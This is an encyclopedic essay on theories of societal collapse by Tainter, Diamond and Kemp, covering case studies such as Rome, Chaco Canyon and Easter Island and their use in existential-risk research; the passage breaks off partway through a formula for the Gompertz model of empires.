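# Theories of societal collapse and their use in existential-risk research

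## What counts as a collapse, and why existential-risk researchers study it

Societal collapse is a rapid, large loss of a society's established political and social complexity, often with a fall in population. The best-known cases include the Western Roman Empire, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece and the cities of the Classic Maya. Archaeologists and historians compare such cases to explain why some societies broke down. Existential-risk researchers, who study how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, use the same cases to judge whether today's global civilisation could collapse and whether people would recover.

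Three authors dominate the discussion. Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, attributes collapse to the growing amount of resources a society needs to sustain its complexity. Jared Diamond, a geographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, stresses environmental damage and poor responses to it. Luke Kemp, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, blames domination and inequality. They disagree about causes partly because they disagree about which events need explaining.

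### Competing definitions

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By complexity he means the size of a society, the number and variety of its parts and specialised roles, and the arrangements that hold them together. A hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

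In Tainter's definition, "established" means that the society had maintained its level of complexity, or had been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore classes Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire as an unsuccessful attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most. Slower or smaller losses count only as weakness and decline. Signs of collapse include weaker central control, fewer specialised occupations, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government. Societies of any size can collapse, so villagers who give up farming and return to mobile foraging have collapsed in Tainter's sense, just as Rome did. Tainter observes that population usually drops sharply, "whether as cause or as consequence", but his definition does not require it.

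Diamond's working definition of a collapse, in *Collapse*, is a drastic decrease in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He arrived at it by ruling out two extremes. If a collapse required everyone to die, the Greenland Norse might qualify but most recognised cases would not. If any sharp setback were enough, the American downturn of 2008 and the Irish famine of 1846–1851 would count, and he thinks most people would call neither a collapse.

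The two definitions also treat time differently. Tainter limits how long the fall may take, while Diamond requires the loss to last. Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up in 2181 BCE, and by Tainter's account order began to return fifty years later. Tainter counts this as a collapse, but whether it meets Diamond's definition depends on what he means by "extended", and he gives no figure.

Neither version explains why anyone should fear collapse. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* gives the example of the colonial empires of the mid-twentieth century, which disintegrated and whose hierarchies flattened, a result most people would celebrate. The university's researchers propose to define collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* uses a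 similar definition, a steep decline in the capacity to provide food, housing and security. Diamond has moved in the same direction. In the OER Project's teaching video *Collapse*, he describes a big decrease in population or standard of living and no longer mentions complexity.

The objection is weaker against Tainter than it looks, because he himself notes that the Spanish, French and British empires ended without government collapsing at home. A needs-based definition is hard to apply to the distant past, because palaces survive far better than evidence of who ate well. It also assumes that people were worse off after a collapse, which is a question worth investigating. Complexity is the better measure for comparing ancient cases, as long as researchers don't assume that losing it is always a disaster.

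### The end of Roman rule in the West

Rome is the standard example of collapse, and it shows how much depends on the definition. The empire split permanently into western and eastern halves in 395 CE, and the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, so a state indisputably ended.

Whether a society collapsed is less clear. Tainter calls Rome the prime example, but his time limit for a collapse is "a few decades". The empire's division and the deposition of its last western emperor were 81 years apart, and he traces its troubles back to the second century. On a strict reading of his limit, much of the Roman story would count as decline. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay proposing a rival theory of slow "catabolic" collapse, raises the same objection to many of Tainter's cases, which took centuries.

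Kemp reports in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the population of the city of Rome fell from around 1 million to 30,000. That is a loss of 97 per cent for one city, but Diamond's definition requires a decline over a considerable area. Elsewhere, people's experiences varied enormously. Kemp imagines a woman born in 360 in a prosperous market town in Roman Britain, with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. At sixty, she would have lived in a Britain with no large towns, no currency and no Roman administration. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

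Much of Roman culture also continued under Germanic kings, who kept its language and customs alive, and the eastern half of the empire lasted roughly another thousand years. For this reason, many historians and archaeologists now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse". They can use that word and still accept what happened in Britain, because they are judging cultural continuity, while Tainter's definition concerns political structure. On the evidence Kemp gives, Britain collapsed within a single lifetime by both Tainter's and Diamond's definitions. The rest of the West lost its common government more slowly and unevenly, and the East did not collapse in this period.

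### Four outcomes that are often confused

The mildest is state termination, the end of a particular state. According to an article on the website Resilience, this covers everything from a new ruling elite to a full-scale collapse with loss of government, written records and population. All past states have ended, after an average of 326 years by Kemp's count, but he stresses that most did not end in societal collapse.

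People often confuse the end of a state with the collapse of a society. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death in organisms, to hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of termination rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. Washington State University's press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), gives the sample as 324 states over five millennia, but its headline replaces "states" with "societies" and "termination" with "collapse". In such data, a dynasty's loss of the throne to a rival counts as a termination even if the same officials continue to collect taxes.

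Kemp reserves the term "societal collapse" for cases in which several systems of power, including government, the economy and population, break down together, fairly fast and for a long time. The Great Depression was only an economic collapse. Mycenaean Greece after about 1200 BCE is a clear case of societal collapse. Its palaces burned or fell one after another, writing disappeared, and the skilled crafts that the palaces had supported vanished with them.

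A global collapse would be a loss of this kind across the world's connected societies, and it has never happened. The nearest precedent is regional: the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed in under a century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "civilizational collapse" as a large and persistent decline in the capacities needed to sustain contemporary global civilisation, and sets no numerical threshold. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a related concept, global catastrophic risk, as the probability of losing 25 per cent of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They admit that the 25 per cent figure is partly arbitrary and say they chose it to mark an unprecedented loss.

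An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Kemp and colleagues find the usual wording "deeply ambiguous", because people must agree on what humanity should value before they can say what counts as lost potential. Since the loss must be permanent, a global collapse that people eventually repair is not existential, however terrible it is. A collapse would usually count if humanity survived but never regained industrial civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a collapse may last very long and still be recoverable.

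A state's termination can lead to societal collapse if it brings down the economy and public order that depended on the state. Collapse can then spread across borders through trade, finance and food supply. Kemp and colleagues describe "synchronous failures", in which crises in several systems reinforce one another and spread between countries, and cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a modern example. For global collapse to become an existential catastrophe, something must kill the survivors or prevent rebuilding. One possibility is what Kemp and colleagues call latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, climate damage that a stable world might cope with could overwhelm a world trying to recover from nuclear war. Each step needs its own cause, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others, so we can learn little about the chance of extinction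 from a list of fallen dynasties alone.

### How researchers study past collapses

Most of the evidence is archaeological. Excavations of Indus Valley cities show that central control was failing by about 1750 BCE. Builders reused old bricks, split large houses into smaller units and let street fronts fall out of line, and potters set up kilns inside the city walls. For Mycenaean Greece, Tainter reports survey counts of 320 occupied settlements in the thirteenth century BCE, 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. Estimates of the population decline range from 75 to 90 per cent.

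Researchers need accurate dates to tell whether a loss was rapid. For the Maya lowlands, Tainter compares radiocarbon dates from elite and commoner remains, which helps to show whether rulers and farmers disappeared together. For the Olmec, Mexico's oldest civilisation, he can date the end only to somewhere in the last few centuries BCE. That is too imprecise to show that the collapse took only a few decades, as his own test requires. Tree rings, lake sediments and cave deposits give a separate record of drought and temperature. These records can show that a dry spell coincided with a collapse, but the drought may have been only a minor problem for a state that was already failing.

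Skeletons provide evidence about people who left no writing, but more about some than others. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* examines burials from eighteen centuries and estimates that a twenty-year-old could expect to live about 21 more years in the late Byzantine period, and under 13 in the period after it. But the skeletons of infants and young children were less than 9 per cent complete on average, and the survival analysis had to exclude everyone under ten.

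Written sources have the opposite fault, since they preserve the views of a few people in great detail. Kemp calls the result "the 1 per cent view of history". His example is Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt after the Old Kingdom broke up, whose tomb inscription describes people so hungry that they ate their own children. Tainter relies on texts of this sort in his summary of the period, which describes looting, famine and peasants carrying shields as they ploughed. Kemp contrasts the texts with the graves. Tombs of people outside the elite became richer and more common, and there is little sign of mass starvation. Ankhtifi, who gained power when the pharaoh lost it, also had good reason to present himself as a saviour. The graves are not conclusive, because the poorest Egyptians had no substantial tombs in either period, but they are a reason to doubt that the inscription describes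 ordinary life accurately.

The bias also affects estimates of how many people died. According to Kemp, about nine in ten of Rome's subjects worked the land at the empire's peak. People who leave a city for the countryside leave few traces, so archaeologists may be unable to tell whether a population died or dispersed. This is a particular problem for Diamond's definition, under which a fall in population can be enough to count as a collapse.

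Large databases now allow comparison across hundreds of cases, but their size does not remove the bias. Kemp uses the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), which covers more than 300 states, and the Seshat Global History Databank, maintained by a group of archaeologists and historians. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 political units from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, but it includes only units attested in a written source and, with rare exceptions, only those that covered at least 5,000 square kilometres and lasted at least fifty years. An average lifespan calculated from that list would be too high, because the units that failed fastest are missing. No such list can cover societies that never wrote. Tainter supposes that many hundreds or thousands of them collapsed, and that archaeologists know of only a small minority.

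### How the two fields met

Existential-risk researchers study past collapses because these are the closest thing available to observed cases of the events that worry them, which have not occurred. Kemp also sees history as a way to look for causes that different threats share. He complains that studies of global risk tend to become a checklist of nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and AI, each with its own technical fix.

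The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is the main institutional link between collapse research and existential-risk research. The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price launched it in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015. CSER's *About us* page names civilisational collapse alongside human extinction as a risk the centre aims to reduce, and lists biology, the environment and AI among its research areas. The centre also brought in people who study the past. CSER's *Modelling Societal Collapse Workshop (Invite only)* announces a meeting, timed to precede a public lecture by Diamond, on whether researchers can compare collapses and use them to build predictive models, or whether each society fails in its own way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has also funded existential-risk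 work, funded a continuously updated review of the collapse literature, which opened with *Mapping out collapse research*.

Collapse scholars and existential-risk researchers both contributed to *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), edited by Miguel Centeno and three colleagues from a Princeton research group on systemic risk. Its twenty chapters range from the Bronze Age and the Black Death to bee colonies and nuclear weapons. Tainter wrote the second chapter, on how scholars explain collapse, and Kemp wrote the third, on how inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. Haydn Belfield, an existential-risk researcher who worked at CSER, wrote the fourth, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk".

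## Tainter and Diamond on why societies collapse

Tainter's theory of costly complexity and Diamond's theory of environmental damage and poor responses are both easy to illustrate and hard to test.

### Tainter's argument

Tainter argues that societies solve problems largely by becoming more complex. For example, a state that suffers border raids builds garrisons, then needs collectors and clerks to raise the taxes that fund them. All of this takes energy, which in a farming society means grain, animals and human labour. A complex society needs more energy per person than a simple one.

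People usually try the cheapest and most general solutions first, so later ones cost more and achieve less. As a result, the marginal return on complexity, meaning the extra benefit from one more unit of spending, falls. A society cannot stop at the best point because new problems keep arising. Much of the later spending only restores what people had before, as when a state pays for irrigation to return failing harvests to their old level.

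Falling returns make collapse more likely in two ways. The state uses up its spare capacity and savings on routine costs, so it has nothing left to deal with an invasion or a long drought. Peasants, landowners and whole provinces also get less for their taxes, which gives them more reason to break away or stop defending the state. Eventually a shock will come that the society could once have survived but no longer can. A new source of energy, such as conquered land or fossil fuel, postpones the problem. Tainter (1996) argues in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that problem-solving systems eventually need growing energy subsidies, or they collapse.

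Suppose a society with complexity C gains 20√C units of grain a year from that complexity and uses 2C units a year to maintain it.

| Complexity (C) | Benefit (20√C) | Cost (2C) | Net benefit | Benefit from one more unit (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 160 | 128 | 32 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each extra unit of complexity uses 2 units of grain, so adding complexity increases the surplus until C reaches 25 and reduces it after that. Suppose defending against an invasion needs 40 units. At C = 25, one year's surplus is enough. At C = 64, the society has more soldiers and officials, but its surplus falls 8 units short. At C = 100, it has no surplus.

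In this example the marginal return falls from the first unit, while the net benefit keeps rising until C = 25. Evidence of falling returns therefore does not show that a society is in danger unless we also know that the extra benefit has dropped below the extra cost. The example also does not explain why anyone would go past 25. Tainter argues that new problems force the spending, while Kemp's revision of the theory puts more weight on rulers who gain from complexity that others pay for.

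### Rome and Chaco Canyon

Rome's early conquests more than paid for themselves. The Romans seized the Macedonian king's treasury in 167 BCE and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon in 130 BCE raised the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BCE brought it to 340 million. But a province's accumulated wealth could be plundered only once, while its garrison and governor cost money every year. Rome also ran out of rich neighbours it could beat. Britain probably never repaid the cost of conquering it, and Persia was too strong and too far away.

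From Augustus onwards, emperors had to run the empire mainly on yearly taxes, most of them from farming. These taxes often fell short, and in 64 CE Nero began putting more base metal into the silver denarius. By the figures Tainter uses, the coin averaged 91.8 per cent silver under Nero, 76.2 per cent under Marcus Aurelius and 58.3 per cent under Septimius Severus. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235 CE.

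Marcus Aurelius inherited a large surplus in 161 and spent it on wars against Germanic tribes, during a plague that killed up to a third of the people in some areas. He then auctioned palace valuables to keep fighting. Later emperors doubled the army and the civil service and taxed farmers so heavily that many abandoned their land. Some provincials welcomed the invaders, and in 378 Balkan miners joined the Visigoths en masse. The Republic had survived Hannibal's invasion of Italy, but the much larger Empire fell to enemies that Tainter judged to be economically and militarily weaker.

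The survival of the eastern empire fits this account. By one estimate Tainter cites, the West had a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. The debasement of the coinage is weaker evidence. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, point out that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. If silver was running out, emperors would have had to debase the coinage even without a growing bureaucracy. The pay rises are also weaker evidence, because part of each only made up for the debased coinage.

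Tainter's case of Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico, shows a falling return more directly. Farming communities across the surrounding basin pooled their food, so a good harvest in one place could cover a bad one elsewhere. The first communities to join had varied growing conditions, but later ones mostly had land similar to what was already in the network, so each added less insurance. Meanwhile, the canyon's leaders began a building boom. The system broke down during a drought that lasted from 1134 to 1181. Tainter does not blame the drought, because the Chacoans had survived three earlier ones. That argument works only if the earlier droughts were about as bad, and this one was very long, at 47 years.

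### Patents and the cost of research

For modern societies, Tainter relies heavily on patent data. American patent applications fell between 1941 and 1960 relative to both the number of researchers and the money spent on research. Industrial research staff grew 5.6-fold from 1930 to 1954, yet corporate patents rose by only 23 per cent between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. Although these figures cover slightly different years, they imply that patents per researcher fell by more than three-quarters.

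Fritz Machlup, the economist who compiled much of the data, offered another explanation: military research was growing, and it seldom leads to patents. Tainter replies that patents per scientist and engineer had been falling since 1900, long before the military boom. He also cites a survey of 50 countries, many with little military research, in which inventions per scientist fell almost everywhere between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. In later work, according to Utah State University, he found that research teams have grown while patents per inventor have dropped sharply.

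This is a good answer to Machlup, but the larger problem is that a patent count gives a trivial gadget the same weight as a new industry, so it can't measure how much a society benefits from research. The figures are fair evidence that invention has become more expensive, but they don't show that research costs more than it is worth. Tainter would need to show that to argue that research makes a society vulnerable.

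### Can the theory be tested?

Nobody has a good measure of complexity over time. Even *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which is inspired by Tainter, calls the evidence scarce. Tainter concedes that no collapsed ancient society kept the records needed for a quantitative test, and that such data are hard to collect even today. He instead asks whether his framework helps make sense of Rome, the Maya and Chaco, three very different cases. This is a weak test, because a wrong theory can also make sense of a case.

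A second objection is that anyone can fit the theory to any outcome. If a society fell, its returns must have been too low, and if it survived, it must have found new energy or been spared a big enough shock. Tainter replies that the theory implies costs should climb while benefits stagnate before a collapse, and returns should improve afterwards. In all three of his cases, costs rose substantially shortly before the collapse. He adds that after Rome fell, the smaller Germanic kingdoms resisted invaders better and more cheaply, and North Africa grew richer under the Vandals.

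The recovery afterwards is Tainter's best evidence, since most theories of collapse would not lead us to expect it. But he chose the cases knowing how they ended, and he doesn't say how low returns must fall before a society is in danger. He also argues that the eastern empire could not have collapsed, because a rival such as Persia would have taken it over. This may be true, but it removes an obvious case that could have counted against his theory. A fairer test would start with societies whose returns were falling and count how many of them collapsed.

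Bardi and colleagues built a simple computer model of four quantities, which are natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. The economy uses up resources and pays for the bureaucracy, and each flow depends on the size of the quantities it connects. When resources cannot renew themselves, the economy and bureaucracy grow and then shrink, usually faster than they grew. Plotting production against the size of the bureaucracy gives a curve similar to Tainter's. The model's curve also suggests that cutting the bureaucracy during the decline does not bring back earlier prosperity.

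The model assumes that resources run out, which makes decline, the most important part of this result, unavoidable. It uses bureaucracy as a measure of complexity and production as a measure of complexity's benefits, and Bardi and colleagues did not fit it to any particular society. In the 2018 preprint, they said the results supported Tainter. The published version, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2019), reverses the causal claim, arguing that complexity declines because resources become harder to exploit. The model therefore produces Tainter's curve without his mechanism, so finding such a curve in historical data would not show which explanation was right.

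### Diamond's five factors

Diamond's theory gives resources a much larger role, though it covers more than its reputation suggests. His five factors are environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trading partners, and a society's response to its problems. According to a review in American Scientist (2005), he suggested a fuller title for his book that names all five, and some societies in the book overexploited their environment and survived.

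Norse Greenland is Diamond's strongest case for his whole list of factors. The settlers damaged fragile land, the climate cooled, relations with the Inuit were sometimes hostile, and trade with Norway dwindled. The Norse kept to European ways and disappeared in the fifteenth century, while the Inuit stayed. Two peoples faced the same cold with different results, which is good evidence that a society's responses matter. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, doubts that we can generalise from this case. He argues that Greenland could never have supported a medieval European society indefinitely. He also denies that it was a collapse, because the Norse died or left and no simpler Norse society took their place.

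Tainter's main objection to explaining collapse by resource shortages dates from 1988. Complex societies have officials, stores and the power to move labour around, so coping with scarcity may be among the things they do best. If a shortage destroys one society and not another, the interesting question is how the societies differ. His example is late medieval and early modern England, where the loss of forests pushed people towards coal and helped to start the Industrial Revolution. In *Collapse*, Diamond answers with a chapter on how groups make disastrous decisions. They may fail to foresee a problem, fail to notice it, decline to act because powerful people benefit from it, or try to solve it and fail.

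Tainter's own later evidence gives Diamond some support. Around 2100 BCE, the rulers of Ur in southern Mesopotamia expanded irrigation to raise output, and salty groundwater rose into the fields. Yields fell from an earlier average of 2,030 litres of grain per hectare to 1,134 under this dynasty and 718 by 1700 BCE. Tainter says the government either did not know that farming was failing or ignored it, and demanded still more grain. He notes that one scholar disputes the role of salt. But if Tainter's account is right, a complex state made its own scarcity worse, and we cannot assume that administrators will respond sensibly. Scarcity still explains the collapse only when combined with an explanation of why the state responded badly. Diamond's fifth factor, a society's response to its problems, doesn't provide that explanation.

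### Easter Island

Diamond called Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, the closest thing we have to a "pure" ecological collapse, because neither hostile neighbours nor the loss of trading partners played a part. In his account, Polynesian settlers found a palm forest and cut it down for farmland, fuel, canoes and the transport of their giant statues. Without big trees they could no longer build seagoing canoes, so they caught fewer dolphins and large fish. Bare soil eroded and crops failed. War and cannibalism followed, and a population that he thought might have reached 15,000 fell to about 2,000 by the time Europeans arrived in 1722.

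Easter Island certainly lost its forest. PBS's *The Fate of Easter Island* says clearing began soon after people arrived and was largely over by 1600. The evidence for the later steps in the collapse account is much weaker. Tainter notes that a canoe came nearly five kilometres out to meet the Dutch in 1722, far enough to reach deep-water fish. One high-ranking clan controlled that fishing, so most islanders had less to lose from its decline. He also found no research showing that erosion had harmed the island's farming. However, early rubbish heaps contain many dolphin bones and later ones far fewer, so the deep-sea catch probably did shrink. The fall of the statues is poor evidence for a collapse before European contact, because Spanish visitors reported none down in 1770 and Captain Cook found many toppled in 1774.

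The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo challenged the story more fundamentally. Radiocarbon dates from their excavation at Anakena beach put the first settlement at around 1200 CE, centuries later than most earlier estimates. That would leave less time for a huge population to build up. Hunt (2007), in *Rethinking Easter Island's ecological catastrophe*, also compared the island with Hawaii, where forests had declined after Polynesian rats arrived. In *The Statues That Walked*, Hunt and Lipo blame the loss of the forest mainly on rats eating palm seeds, according to History Today's *Collapse and the Limits of Consumption*. They date the human disaster to after European contact, which brought disease and, in the 1860s, Peruvian slave raids. Only 111 islanders remained by 1872, according to PBS.

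Every palm seed found on Easter Island had been gnawed, which shows that rats could stop new palms from replacing old ones, but not what removed the adult trees. Diamond has replied that rats also reached many Pacific islands that kept their forests. In 2025 Hunt and Lipo published a model in which one pair of rats could multiply into millions within about fifty years and eat most of the palm seeds. They accept that people also cleared and burned the land. The model makes the rat explanation plausible but doesn't establish how much of the damage rats did.

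There is better evidence on the population question. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience on Rapa Nui* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites across the island as a rough guide to its population. They simulated many possible population histories, worked out what dates each would produce, and kept the histories whose dates matched the real ones. Some versions of the model allowed palm loss or changes in climate to reduce the number of people the island could support. None of the best-fitting histories included a crash before 1722. Hunt and Lipo were co-authors of the study. Radiocarbon dates used this way could also miss a short dip in population.

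A separate team, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from DNA in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Nature, 2024). They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between 1670 and 1950 and whose remains are in a Paris museum. A severe population crash leaves the survivors and their descendants with unusually similar DNA. The researchers estimated past population size from the genomes and used simulations to check whether a collapse in the 1600s would show up. They found no sign of one, and they estimated that the population grew until the 1860s. Fifteen people is a small sample, but each genome carries traces of many ancestors. The method could have missed a modest decline, but it should have detected the loss of most of the population, which Diamond proposed.

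Rapa Nui may never have held 15,000 people. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis for Rapa Nui*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a computer to find the islanders' rock gardens in satellite images. They found about 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, far less than earlier surveys had suggested, and estimated that the island could have fed around 3,000 people. This population estimate depends on assumptions about yields and other food, but it is close to the numbers early European visitors reported.

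Together, these studies make a large population crash before European contact very unlikely. They provide less evidence about political complexity. In 2006 Tainter still thought the island had collapsed in his sense, because chiefs had lost power and clans no longer cooperated to move statues. But a 2020 study by DiNapoli and colleagues found that islanders were still building statue platforms after 1722, so his claim now looks doubtful as well.

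### Questioning Collapse and what remains of Diamond's framework

*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, extended the criticism to most of Diamond's cases. Hunt and Lipo wrote the chapter on Easter Island. The contributors argue that societies rarely vanish, that descendants of the Maya and of the Pueblo peoples are still alive today, and that describing societies as choosing to fail, as Diamond does, can blame people for what colonisers did to them. This last criticism is a strong one for Easter Island, which suffered slave raids.

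Diamond replied in a 2010 review in Nature that a society shouldn't be called resilient if everyone in it died, or if most of its people disappeared and it lost writing and government for centuries. This objection is fair for Norse Greenland and the Maya lowlands. The emptying of the southern Maya cities was still a collapse, even though some Maya survived and millions of their descendants live today. But the objection doesn't resolve the dispute about Easter Island, which is over whether the population crashed at all.

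Without Easter Island, Diamond loses his only case of people destroying their society through environmental damage alone, and his comparison between the island and an isolated Earth. His claim that deforestation was a major factor in every past collapse he discusses also fails. The island becomes an example of people who lost their forest and kept farming among the stones. His other cases already involved other causes. His accounts of Chaco and the Maya include drought, and his account of Greenland includes a colder climate.

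Diamond's five factors are still useful as a list of things to investigate, and his comparison between the Norse and the Inuit still supports the idea that responses matter. As a theory, the list has the same weakness as Tainter's. Diamond doesn't say how much weight each factor should have, so some combination of the five will fit almost any collapse. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, Tainter observes that explanations of collapse go in and out of fashion with the issues of the day. His book and Diamond's could both be examples. Diamond's appeared amid growing worry about the environment. Tainter's, which includes tables showing the growing number of British naval officials, came out in the 1980s, when many voters were complaining about big government.

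## Kemp on domination and inequality as causes of collapse

Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that societies collapse because elites take more and more from everyone else, until the society is too weak to survive a shock. Tainter instead blames collapse on the burden of solving problems. Kemp also criticises Diamond for relying on five past cases, four of them small and isolated, and himself draws on dozens of cases and a database of states.

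### How rulers come to dominate

Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" because he thinks it flatters societies that relied on slavery and conquest. He instead uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, mainly through violence, to control energy and labour. A Goliath is broader than a state. For example, Rome's Goliath included the power of masters over slaves and of men over women, both of which existed before the empire.

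According to Kemp, humans had no lasting hierarchies for most of the past 300,000 years. Ice-age foragers couldn't hoard much because they had to carry what they owned, and they could walk away from a bully. They probably also punished people who tried to take charge, as some foragers have done more recently. Kemp describes a hunter among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa who had killed three people. The men of the group shot him with poisoned arrows, and then men and women speared the body to share the responsibility.

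Kemp thinks a minority of people, mostly men, have always wanted to dominate others, and that farming and metalworking gave them the means. Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, describes the three conditions that Kemp calls "Goliath fuel":

- Lootable resources are goods that are easy to see, steal and store. Grain is the main example.
- Monopolisable weapons are ones that a small group can keep for itself. Bronze needed scarce metals and expert smiths, so whoever controlled the supply had an advantage over everyone else.
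- Caged land is territory that people can't easily leave. Natural barriers can create it, and so can rulers. Kemp believes the Great Wall of China was there partly to keep subjects in.

Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids beside the Mississippi, illustrates the argument. Maize reached the area around 900 CE, and by 1050–1100 the city had 10,000 to 15,000 people. One of its mounds contains 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. A few decades later people began to leave. The population halved within fifty years, and just over a century after that the site was empty. Cahokia had a lootable crop and a violent elite, but its people could still leave. Local peoples have no stories about the city, and Kemp suspects this is because those who left wanted to forget it. The lack of stories is weak evidence, since oral traditions can disappear for many reasons.

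In *Remember David*, a generally friendly review, Smaje (2026), a writer on small-scale farming, disputes Kemp's account of the role of grain. Kemp follows the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that states grew up around cereals because tax collectors could see and measure them, while root crops were easier to keep from the state. Smaje's counterexample is Ireland in the mid-nineteenth century, where growing potatoes did not let anyone escape the state. He adds that states can tax land or people without looking at the harvest. In his view, grain mattered because it fed many people in a small area, and dense populations made states possible.

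Ireland is a poor test of how the first states arose, because by then it was under one of the most powerful governments in the world. Smaje's point about density is harder to answer. Grain feeds more people and is easier to tax, so finding early states in grain-growing regions supports both explanations. Kemp's theory could still hold without this argument, because he treats a farming surplus as necessary but not sufficient for a Goliath.

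Smaje also thinks Kemp idealises foragers. To argue that they were not constantly at war, Kemp cites a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites, all older than 10,000 BCE. Only six sites had any sign of violence. Many fatal wounds never touch bone, so the true rate was probably higher, but the survey is hard to reconcile with constant warfare. Kemp also says that his account is "no utopian vision", and that about a quarter of forager children died before their first birthday. He has weaker evidence for describing ice-age politics as democratic. The absence of palaces and rich graves suggests that nobody was much wealthier than anyone else, but it doesn't show who made the decisions.

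A third disagreement concerns rulers. Smaje shares much of Kemp's suspicion of them but thinks he goes too far in treating kings as mere robbers whose subjects would flee if they could. Kemp doesn't reduce rulers' power to force. He also counts control of information, citing priesthoods and bureaucracies as examples, but this still treats belief mainly as something rulers use to manipulate people. Subjects may also have valued a king who settled disputes or kept raiders away, and if so, they had something to lose when he fell.

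### From extraction to collapse

In a Guardian interview, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Kemp says that elites "make societies more fragile" as they extract more wealth from people and land. The results include infighting, corruption, poverty, ill health, overexpansion, environmental damage and bad decisions by a small oligarchy. Eventually disease, war or a change in climate destroys a society that might once have survived it.

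Kemp calls this "diminishing returns on extraction", also the title of his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*. In his account, rulers take the easiest wealth first. They then have to take from poorer people, conquer less profitable places and pay more soldiers to enforce their demands, while members of the elite fight over the proceeds.

Kemp's theory is similar enough to Tainter's diminishing returns on complexity that the same history can support both. Both theories predict rising taxes and growing discontent before a collapse, and some relief for taxpayers afterwards, so Rome's tax burden doesn't favour either one. Neither does the building boom at Chaco Canyon, which Tainter counts as a burden of complexity and Kemp could count as leaders using other people's labour for their own benefit.

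A better test would compare equally complex states with different levels of inequality. Seshat already scores past societies on features such as layers of hierarchy, government and infrastructure, and house sizes and grave goods give a rough measure of inequality. If Kemp is right, the more unequal states should have ended sooner or fallen to milder shocks. If Tainter is right, the more complex states should have been fragile even where wealth was spread fairly evenly. Spending records would support Tainter's theory if they showed extra money going to defence and irrigation that achieved less each time, and Kemp's if they showed it going to palaces and tombs.

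Kemp's evidence for his own mechanism is much less direct. He says in the interview that rising inequality consistently came before collapse, and cites the Maya, Han China and the Western Roman Empire. But almost every large premodern society was very unequal, so we would expect to find inequality before most collapses even if it played no part in them. We also need to know how often inequality rose without a collapse following. The Byzantine Empire had emperors and great landowners, yet it lasted more than 1,000 years.

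Another difficulty is that the theory involves several factors. In a review for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2026) lists territorial overreach, corruption, environmental degradation and poor leadership alongside inequality as the common factors in Kemp's cases. Kemp treats the others largely as results of elite extraction, but the causation could also run the other way. A failed harvest, for example, can force small farmers to sell their land to rich neighbours. Peace Magazine's review also questions whether one theory can explain both fast and slow disintegration. Kemp can reply that the speed depends on the shock, but then his theory explains only why a society was vulnerable, not when or how quickly it would fall.

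Tainter's side has a recent attempt at measurement. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, modelled the territory of fourteen empires with one equation:

growth rate of territory = r(1 − e^(αt))

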